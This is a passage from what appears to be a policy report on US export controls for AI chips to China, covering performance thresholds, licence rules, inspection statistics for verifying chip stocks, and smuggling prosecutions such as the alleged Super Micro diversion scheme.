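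Under the density limits, a seller has to use more silicon for the same speed. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need an area of more than 1,500 square millimetres to keep its density below 1.6, while the H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres. In practice, an ordinary data-centre chip could therefore be sold without restriction only if its TPP was below 2,400.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. At that speed, its area had to exceed 740 square millimetres to stay below the density limit of 3.2. Nvidia used the H100's full-sized processor and removed most of its arithmetic speed. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the American think tank Institute for Progress, describes the H20 as designed specifically to comply with the thresholds.

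Besides its numerical limits, the 2023 test considers whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A chip outside that category is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800, and above that its maker could still sell it to China after notifying BIS. The exemption keeps ordinary gaming hardware out of the licensing system, but an exporter can't tell from a chip's datasheet how BIS will interpret its marketing.

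TPP also leaves out memory speed, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained model. The H20 could read 4,000 gigabytes a second from memory, more than the H100's 3,350, and it kept the H100's fast links. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link speed, now needed a licence for export to China, even though the published limits had not changed.

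Nvidia stopped shipping the H20 after the ban, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. The Institute for Progress recounts that the administration later announced it would approve sales, but had approved only limited quantities by December, and that Chinese regulators had by then banned imports of the chip. A requirement sent by letter can be clear to the company that receives it, but other manufacturers have to learn of it from that company's disclosures. A company also can't rely on the published limits, even if it has designed a product around them.

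### The line of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Its examples are AMD's MI325X and the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) links the rule to President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips.

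The H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes a second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

That is 75% of the speed limit, and the chip's memory is at 74% of the other one. For the MI325X, AMD advertises 1,307.4 trillion operations a second at 16 bits:

1,307.4 × 16 = 20,918

The result is 99.6% of the limit. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China* gives 20,800 because it uses a rounded speed of 1,300. AMD lists a memory bandwidth of 6 terabytes a second, which is 92% of the memory bandwidth limit.

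Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the MI325X with 304 computing units and a top clock speed of 2.1 gigahertz. If AMD raised the clock speed by about 8 megahertz, or 0.4%, the chip's TPP would reach 21,000 and it would lose its eligibility. Lockwood also lists the chip's processing speed with sparsity, which is twice the speed without it. Using that figure would put the TPP at about 41,800, so the MI325X stays under the limit only because the rules exclude sparsity.

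The simplest explanation for the 21,000 limit is that officials chose the products first and then picked a round number just above them. That makes the limit somewhat arbitrary, since a chip's military usefulness doesn't change at 21,000, but it is still clear. A margin of 0.4% causes no dispute because everyone can start from the same published figure. The EU's rule on training computation, by comparison, allows an error of 30%.

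The memory limit is also carefully defined, covering memory both inside and outside the chip's package. Manufacturers must count any connection between the processor and memory as memory bandwidth if they don't count it as link bandwidth, so a designer can't leave it out of both categories. Link bandwidth itself has no limit, and applicants only have to report it.

The performance limits determine how officials will review an application. A seller of MI325Xs can be sure of a case-by-case review but cannot calculate whether BIS will grant the licence.

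### Testing a chip in a laboratory

Chip performance is unusually easy for an outsider to test. Chips of the same model should perform alike, so testing a sample can show how a batch performs, and the tester doesn't need access to the buyer's data centre. Anyone with the chip, a server and ordinary software can time the multiplication of two large matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations. If n is 16,384, that is 8.8 trillion operations, which an H200 at its theoretical peak would finish in about 9 milliseconds. Timing how long the chip takes to copy a large block of data gives a similar test of memory.

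These tests can prove that a chip is too fast more easily than that it is slow enough. Real programs rarely reach the theoretical peak, so a result above the limit shows that the chip's peak is above it too, but a result below the limit may come from poor software or from a restriction that someone could later remove. To calculate the peak, a laboratory also has to establish how many computing units are active and how fast their clock can run. If the manufacturer has deliberately slowed the chip, the laboratory has to find out whether the owner could undo the change.

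Before 2026, manufacturers supplied the performance figures. These were fairly trustworthy for chips on general sale, because understating a chip's speed would lose customers and overstating it would anger them. But when a chip is made only for a restricted market, seller and buyer both gain if the figures understate its performance, and neither has a reason to complain.

The January rule also requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than in the licence application. The laboratory may test a representative sample, which it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and not be controlled by companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything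 from the export apart from its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters who used it lose case-by-case review until they find another.

By these standards, the rule does well on independent verification, although letting the exporter choose the laboratory is a weakness. Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and applications to ship the same chips to China from another country still face a presumption of denial. A seller who wants the more favourable review for a chip made in Taiwan therefore has to ship it through the United States.

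### Conditions that a laboratory cannot test

Other conditions in the same rule are much less clear. An applicant must certify that the exports will not delay any existing or new order from American customers for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

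The second certification is about what factories would have done without the Chinese order. The Institute for Progress points out that the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips compete for much of the same memory, processor manufacturing and packaging capacity. When supply is short, almost any H200 made for China uses memory or production capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American buyer. If the certification is read strictly, few applicants could honestly sign it during a shortage, but a loose reading would let a company sign whenever no American customer had yet complained about a delay. Applicants have to provide supporting data, but the data come from their own order books, and the rule gives no number for "normal".

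The Chinese buyer must screen its users rigorously, and the applicant must describe the screening procedures and the site's physical security. BIS can see whether a description exists, and the rule lets it check certifications by any method it thinks appropriate. But the rule sets no minimum standard for "rigorous" screening, so two reviewers could reasonably disagree about the same application. A limit on chip speed would not protect the interests behind these conditions, and officials may have good reason to want discretion, but the rule as a whole is closer in clarity to its vaguest condition than to its TPP figure.

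### A rule that stayed in the Code

A precise limit is also of little use to an exporter who doesn't know whether it applies. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025. The rule required licences to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions, and added controls on the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

Two days before that deadline, BIS announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the release existed in two versions. The web page referred to a rescission that the department had "announced", and the PDF to one it had "initiated". The department told GAO that the rule would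 remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete.

Rescinding the Diffusion Rule took another year and a half. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March. In May GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that the policy of not enforcing it was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still advised clients that BIS had not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026, as part of the remote-access rule.

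For 18 months, the regulations contained a worldwide licence requirement that officials had said they would not enforce. Most exporters could probably rely on the press release, but a promise not to enforce a rule is easier to reverse than a repeal, and it works only if everyone agrees which obligations it covers.

### Where the buyer is, or where its parent is

Since November 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country have needed a licence for advanced chips even when they operate elsewhere. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm, for example, could not avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia.

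For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into another section of the regulations and made it part of the worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters had to work out whether the older one had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it had not. BIS had stopped enforcing only the part that depended on destination, and the part that depended on headquarters still applied everywhere outside the United States.

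The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. In a statement reported by Quartz (2026), BIS instead called it a clarification of requirements in place since 2023. In Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire blames the non-enforcement policy for letting such subsidiaries buy advanced chips legally.

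BIS's reading better explains how the requirement began, since the requirement predates the Diffusion Rule. But an exporter in 2025 would have had to reconstruct the history of two sections of the regulations to reach that reading. BIS partly acknowledges this difficulty in its guidance, which lets data centres operating in good faith keep using the chips they already have "until further notice". The clarification therefore mostly affects future sales.

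A test based on headquarters is also harder to apply than one based on location. A shipping address shows the country, but identifying a buyer's ultimate parent means tracing ownership through companies that may not publish it. However, the headquarters test prevents a Chinese firm from avoiding the rule by renting a warehouse abroad. Combining the two tests can produce odd results. Under the January 2026 rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen gets case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

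### Redesigned chips

Nvidia has three times designed a chip to fall just within a published limit. Critics of bright-line rules conclude that a precise limit mainly helps companies get around it. Defenders answer that the rule was meant to make companies sell weaker chips in order to comply.

Which side is right depends on what the redesign removed. The A800 kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed but had slower links, a handicap that good engineers can reduce. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. In those cases the limit was clear, but it measured something that Nvidia could reduce without making the chips much less useful. The H20 is better evidence for the defenders. Its TPP is 85% below the H100's, so a buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in arithmetic. The 2023 rule did much of what BIS wanted for training,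 but much less for running finished models, because it did not measure memory.

A vaguer rule, such as one requiring licences for any chip "useful for advanced AI", would have made it riskier for Nvidia to design the H20, but it would also have left makers of mid-range chips unsure whether they needed licences. Publishing a numerical limit and correcting it if it measures the wrong thing seems better, provided the correction comes quickly. BIS took a year to replace the first limits and then about a year and a half to act on the H20, and buyers kept the chips they had bought in the meantime. Corrections also make the rules less stable, and exporters asked for more time to prepare for new ones. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment.

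The January 2026 rule gives manufacturers less reason to redesign chips in this way. It is meant for chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps exports to China at half of a chip's American sales, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero. A manufacturer could still design another chip below the 2023 thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20, but it would now have to expect a letter from BIS requiring an export license.

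How much a weakened chip matters also depends on what else the buyer could get. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of 12,032, about five times the H20's and three-quarters of the H200's. But Huawei cannot make enough of them, and the Institute for Progress expects H200 sales to add to China's supply rather than replace domestic chips. It estimates that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more. A limit on each chip's speed therefore raises the price of a large cluster without preventing anyone from building it. A cap on the number of chips can prevent that, but only if officials know how many have reached the buyer, including undeclared ones.

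## How likely, how reliable and how early detection must be

A cap on the number of chips a buyer may hold can be as precise as a limit on chip speed, but it doesn't constrain a buyer who can exceed it unnoticed. Detection must also be early and reliable. An agency may catch most smugglers, but two years late, or it may catch them promptly but also accuse hundreds of honest companies.

Four numbers describe how detectable a violation is: the chance that the inspector detects it, the rate of false alarms, the time from the start of the violation to its detection, and the size of the smallest violation that matters. The size has to be settled first, because an inspector who is 90% likely to notice ten thousand missing chips may have almost no chance of noticing ten.

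### How small and how soon

Nuclear inspectors decided decades ago how much missing material they should be able to detect and how quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A country could remove that much at once or gradually over an accounting period, so inspectors have to look for both.

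The time limit for detection depends on how long the country would then need to make the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days if it starts from plutonium metal, one to three months if the plutonium is still in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the agency's glossary set detection goals to match: one month for fresh material that can go straight into a weapon, three months for such material in used fuel, and a year for material that needs further processing. The match is only loose, because someone who took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts almost three weeks before the next one.

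American arms negotiators worked with a similar idea but without fixed figures. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) gives a similar description of the standard American governments have applied. Nitze's standard allows for small breaches, some of which are honest mistakes. A working paper from the arms-control project Deep Cuts gives the example of commanders in the field who may not know the details of an agreement. The standard is stricter about time, because violations must be detected while a response would still work.

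For a limit on training, the counterpart of a significant quantity is the number of chips with which someone could finish a forbidden run before an inspector finds them. The hardware formula for training computation gives that number if we solve it for the chips:

N = C / (L × H × U)

Here C is the limit, L is the time in seconds before detection, and H × U is a chip's actual speed. The table assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

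| Time before detection | Chips to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 975 | 9,750 |
| 90 days | 325 | 3,250 |
| One year | 80 | 800 |

A developer with half as many chips can do the same training in twice the time, but someone with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't make up the shortfall by waiting. A regulator choosing the smallest violation that matters must therefore also choose how quickly it expects to find one.

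The compute figures are also less stable than the nuclear ones, because the plutonium figure is set by physics and stays roughly constant, while the number of chips needed falls as algorithms improve. If the required computation halved every year, 3,250 chips would become about 400 after three years. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a method of enforcement stops working. They put the smallest facility that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, which is already more than any number in the table.

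How early detection must come depends on the violation. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes models in which the inspector must meet a critical deadline from models in which every day of delay counts. A training run mostly fits the first kind, because once it ends, the developer can copy the model elsewhere, and seizing the chips will not undo that. Smuggled chips are closer to the second kind, because their owner benefits from them every month. Finding them after two years is worse than finding them after one, but still worth doing.

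### How large a sample

Suppose a company declares 65,000 chips at one data centre, and an inspector wants to know whether 3,250 of them are missing. She cannot test them all, so she picks n at random. Let d be the share of chips that are missing or fake, here 5%, and let s be the chance that she detects a fake when she tests one.

For any one chip she picks, the chance that it is a fake and that she recognises it is s × d. The chance that she finds nothing wrong is 1 − s × d. If each pick is independent of the others, the chance of finding nothing wrong in n picks is that number multiplied by itself n times, so:

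chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − s × d)^n

The formula is approximate because she doesn't test the same chip twice, and each genuine chip she rules out makes fakes slightly more common among the rest. With 65,000 chips the difference is negligible. With 200 chips, ten of them fake, a sample of 59 and a perfect test would give a 97% chance of finding at least one fake, instead of 95%.

| Chance that the test recognises a fake (s) | Chance of detection with 59 chips | Sample needed for 95% |
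|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.2 | 45% | 299 |
| 0 | 0% | No sample is large enough |

With a perfect test, the inspector needs to check fewer than one chip in a thousand. The sample size depends on the share of fakes and hardly at all on the size of the stock. But a fixed number of missing chips is a smaller share of a larger stock, so detecting it takes a larger sample. If the same 3,250 chips were missing from a stock of 650,000, the share would be 0.5% and she would need to test 598.

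The IAEA calculates its samples in a similar way and keeps the chance of selecting a defective item separate from the chance of identifying it. Its usual targets for the chance of detection are 20%, 50% and 90%. If 5% of items are defective and the test is perfect, these targets require samples of 5, 14 and 45 items. Even at the 20% target, someone who keeps up the same deception through ten inspections has an 89% chance of being caught. The agency also warns that an inspection can miss its target if the measurement fails to recognise defects.

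A larger sample does not help when s is zero. The agency's list of concealment methods includes replacing missing fuel with dummy fuel assemblies, and diverters have already deceived an inspection of AI servers. An inspector who counts server cases and reads their labels will always notice an empty rack but never a convincing case with no AI chips inside, even if she reads all 65,000 labels. Opening 59 servers and running a test program on the chips would be far more useful.

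Even the middle row of the table is optimistic, because it assumes that her test has a separate 20% chance of detecting each fake. If the owner made all the fakes the same way, the test will probably detect either all of them or none. If the test has a 20% chance of working on this kind of fake, a sample of 59 gives a 19% chance of detection, and no sample can raise that chance above 20%.

### Why the owner must not know when or where

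The formula also assumes that the owner cannot predict the inspector's choices. An owner who knows which racks she will open can put the genuine chips there, and one who knows the date can borrow chips from another site for the day.

Nuclear inspectors have remedies for both. They sometimes inspect several plants at once, so that the operators can't show them the same material twice. The IAEA also visits fuel plants at random and at short notice. The operator keeps sending its records to an electronic mailbox before it knows whether a visit is coming, so it can't adjust them to suit one. A data centre could deposit its chips' serial numbers and rack positions in the same way every day.

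Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces an operator who may want to break a rule and who chooses how and when to do so. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that this differs from ordinary quality control, where faults are not timed to avoid inspection. The standard survey, *Inspection Games* by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, discusses how to use limited inspections strategically and when an inspector gains by announcing her strategy.

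If a regulator can make only one inspection a year and always makes it in June, the operator can safely break the rule in July. The regulator does better to choose the month at random, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, calculates the best probabilities to use when the operator sees every inspection. If the operator would lose as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful violation, the regulator should inspect in the first month with a probability of 1/13. If it has not yet inspected, the probability should rise to 1/12 in the second month, 1/11 in the third, and so on. At the start of the year, each of the first eleven months therefore has the same 1/13 chance of an inspection, so none of them is safer for cheating than the others. The last month has a 2/13 chance.

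The regulator can publish these odds. In von Stengel's model, an inspector who openly commits to the lottery does better than one who doesn't, because the operator then obeys the rule as long as an inspection remains. After the last inspection, the operator can break the rule freely until the year ends. A regulator can avoid this by holding a separate draw each month, so that a visit in March doesn't rule out one in April, but then it can't know in advance how many visits it will have to pay for. Whether the risk deters anyone also depends on the penalty.

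### False alarms

Inspecting a server can give a nearly certain answer. Screening customers is harder, because honest companies often look suspicious. Suppose cloud providers screened 10,000 customers, 10 of them violators, with a test that is right 95% of the time about both honest customers and violators. The test would flag 9 or 10 violators, along with about 500 of the 9,990 honest customers. Fewer than one in fifty flagged customers would be a violator, because honest customers outnumber violators by almost a thousand to one.

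A high rate of false alarms makes detection slower as well as more expensive, because someone has to investigate each alarm. If a team can clear ten cases a week, 510 alarms will take it about a year, and the average violator will have another six months before anyone looks at its case.

The providers could demand stronger evidence before flagging anyone, but they would then miss more violators. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that the test gives each customer a score and that the scores of honest customers and violators form two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

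| Share of honest customers flagged | False alarms | Violators flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 or 10 |
| 1% | 100 | about 8 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 6 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, most flagged customers are honest. The IAEA commonly sets the false-alarm rate in its statistical tests at about 1%, to limit how many apparent discrepancies its staff must investigate. That rate is manageable when inspectors test a few hundred accounts of nuclear material, but less so for a large provider's whole customer list.

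Allan Krass, in a 1985 book for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, wrote that verification serves both to deter violations and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance, and that these purposes can conflict. False alarms could cause such a conflict, because a very sensitive test deters violators but also leads to frequent unfounded accusations against parties that comply. Krass thought there was no general answer to how much verification is enough, and that the parties to each agreement had to negotiate their own.

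### Combining signals

A second test can remove most false alarms if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the providers apply two tests, each right 95% of the time, and investigate only customers who fail both. If the errors are independent, an honest customer has a 5% × 5% chance of failing both, or one in 400. That leaves about 25 false alarms and 9 true ones, so about one in four of the customers investigated would be a violator.

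Real errors are rarely independent. A new company that uses a registration agent's address may fail both an address check and an ownership check for the same innocent reason. If half of the honest customers who fail one check also fail the other, 250 false alarms remain. A front company with good forged papers may also pass both checks, because both depend on the papers. Comparing the papers with something the customer did not supply, such as the amount of computing it uses, would help more than a third check on the same documents.

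An investigation can also start when either of two signals raises an alarm. This catches more violators but produces the false alarms of both signals. For the 10,000 customers, that would mean nearly a thousand false alarms, so this approach suits signals that seldom go off by mistake.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), consider every verification tool imperfect, so they suggest that data centres supplement the main record of what the chips are doing with sensors for power use, heat, sound and other signals. Each sensor would have its own root of trust, the protected hardware that confidence in its readings depends on. To go unnoticed, an owner who tampered with the chips would have to deceive every sensor at once. If three independent sensors each have a 50% chance of noticing the tampering, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%.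 If all three run on software with the same flaw, that chance could be only 50%.

The START treaty of 1991, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, deliberately used this kind of overlap. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) describes the treaty's measures as protection against the failure of any single source. American monitors lived at the Votkinsk missile factory and tracked production of mobile missiles. Russia also had to display such missiles in the open at intervals for American satellites to photograph. Concealing a missile from the factory monitors would not have hidden it from the satellites.

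### From an alarm to proof

An inspector who finds one fake in a sample of 59 chips has detected a violation, or at least something that needs explaining, but she doesn't know how large it is. Anything from about 30 to 5,900 fakes in a stock of 65,000 would fit that result reasonably well, so she needs a second, larger sample. The IAEA has follow-up sampling plans for this purpose. She also doesn't know who is responsible. The owner may have sold the genuine chips, a distributor may have delivered fakes, or an employee may have stolen the originals.

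Detection, attribution and proof are separate steps, and each needs more evidence than the one before. A satellite image may reveal a large data centre without showing who rents it, and a rental contract may identify the customers without showing what model they trained. The proof needed depends on the response. A cloud provider can suspend an account on strong suspicion, but a prosecutor needs enough evidence to convince a court.

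When one government suspects another of breaking a treaty, there is often no court it must convince. The Congressional Research Service separates monitoring (collecting data) and analysis (interpreting the data) from evaluation, in which political leaders decide whether the other side has broken the treaty. It describes evaluation as essentially political, because the evidence and the treaty's wording usually leave some doubt.

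Two Soviet sites from the 1980s show how much the steps can differ. American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983. The US government said its location broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking satellites, and conceded the breach only in 1989. Thielmann credits the radar's dismantling to sustained diplomacy. At Sary Shagan, the Reagan administration believed the Soviet Union had a powerful ground-based laser, which would have raised questions under the same treaty. American scientists who visited in 1989 concluded that the administration had vastly exaggerated what the laser could do. Both sites had looked like evidence of a violation from a distance, and only a visit showed that the alarm over the second was false.

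Rule-writers can make violations easier to prove by choosing what the inspector has to prove. The 2001 IAEA glossary's examples of possible anomalies include refused access, broken seals and tampering with the agency's equipment, as well as missing material. The same approach would work for chips. If a rule requires owners to admit inspectors and account for every chip, an inspector who is refused entry or finds an unexplained gap in the inventory can prove a breach without finding out where the chips went.

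## Finding smuggled chips

US export law does not require foreign owners to account for every AI chip they hold. Officials looking for smuggled chips rely on sellers' and buyers' paperwork, a limited number of visits and tips from informants.

### Where evidence of diversion comes from

When a company ships AI chips out of the United States, it files an electronic declaration that lists the goods, their value, the destination and the buyer. Officials can check the declaration against lists of restricted companies and earlier shipments. But the exporter writes the declaration, and it covers only the first trip. If a server goes from California to Taiwan and later to Malaysia, US law regulates the second trip too, but nobody files a US declaration for it. Many AI chips never pass through the United States, because factories in Taiwan make them and install them in servers nearby.

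Sales records cover more of the route. Chip companies sell to server makers, which sell to distributors or data-centre operators, which may sell again. US rules require companies to keep records of controlled sales for five years, so investigators who find a chip in the wrong place can use its serial number to trace it back to the first buyer. Tracing chips forward is harder. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably involved Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

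BIS also publishes lists of red flags, the warning signs that should make a seller look more closely. In May 2025 it added some for AI chips, such as a customer that bought no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space for its order. A seller that finds a red flag can still make the sale, but has to resolve the flag first, usually by asking the customer for more documents.

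Trade statistics can reveal a sudden rise in shipments to a country with few data centres, but they are easy to misread. According to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2%. Customers were mostly using Singapore offices to pay, so mistaking the first figure for deliveries would wrongly suggest large-scale smuggling.

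In an end-use check, an official visits the building. BIS makes some of these visits before it grants a licence and others, called post-shipment verifications, after delivery. The host government has to agree to the visit. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if the government delays for 60 days, BIS can put the company on a list of buyers it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can put the company on the Entity List, whose members need a licence for most American goods.

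BIS has few people for this work. It has about a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. The agency makes somewhat more than a thousand end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to chemicals. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. That money also pays for writing the rules and processing licences.

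### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Drawing largely on public reports of smuggling, the paper estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

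Another approach is to add up reported deals. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, or at least $800 million in total. A server with eight AI chips costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, depending on the generation, so $800 million would buy about 13,000 to 21,000 chips. Black-market prices may be higher, which would reduce the number, but the total leaves out smaller networks and any further deals by the same eight.

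In principle, an analyst could also subtract the chips that owners can account for from the chips that manufacturers have sold, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. The stock is too large for this to work yet. A 1% error in Epoch AI's total of 15 million H100-equivalents would be 150,000, slightly more than CNAS's middle estimate for a year of smuggling.

The estimates vary so widely that officials cannot tell what share of smuggling they catch. A few large prosecutions may cover most of the trade if 10,000 chips a year enter China illegally, but they cover very little of it if the figure is 300,000.

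### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant.

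In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as Company-1, order servers as if for the firm's own use. By their account, Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

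Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, which would be some 40,000 to 67,000 chips at the prices above. Prosecutors do not say how many of them went to China over the whole period, but they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers did between late April and mid-May 2025. That is perhaps 8,000 to 14,000 chips in about three weeks, close to the lowest CNAS estimate for all of 2024. If the allegation is true, the low end of the CNAS range is hard to believe, unless smuggling grew very quickly between the two years.

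So far only Sun has admitted guilt. He entered his plea on 8 October, according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that the plea covers four counts. Three are the conspiracies charged in March: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The fourth, conspiracy to obstruct justice, is new. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the plea agreement is dated 12 November and requires Sun to provide information and to testify if prosecutors ask. A judge will sentence him in September 2027.

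Sun's plea establishes that he took part in the conspiracies, but it does not prove every detail of the indictment or bind the other defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

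On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who remains a fugitive. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that he used his own companies as a front to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Prosecutors say that some customers of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, have ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports the department's claim that one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. These are allegations, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement.

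### The paper trail, the audit and the inspection

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the March indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers. BIS advises sellers, in its list of red flags, to ask about data-centre space, but the allegedly false leases were enough to satisfy that check. The checks failed because compliance staff relied on documents from the people they were checking, two of whom, if prosecutors are right, held senior posts at Super Micro.

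The compliance team inspected the goods in August 2025 and, EconoTimes reports, counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had staged thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas, and that the real ones had already gone to China. They also accuse Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, one auditor was away from the site and staying with the buyer.

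If most of the 2,107 servers counted were dummies, switching on a few chosen at random would have been a far better test than counting them all. Doing that in a warehouse takes electricity and someone who knows the equipment, and it is much slower than reading labels. Storing the servers in a warehouse should also have raised questions. AI servers lose value quickly as new chips come out, so a genuine buyer has little reason to leave thousands of them in storage.

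Prosecutors say that some of the same dummies were in place when the Commerce Department inspected in December 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies and their boxes. EconoTimes reports that this was recorded on 18 December, the day before the inspection, and that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

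The U.S. Attorney's Office describes this as an "attempt to pass" the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded. The officials may well have noticed. But cheating was easier because the brokers evidently knew when the visit would happen and expected the inspectors to rely on stickers. A serial number stored inside the chip and read electronically would have been much harder to transfer than a sticker.

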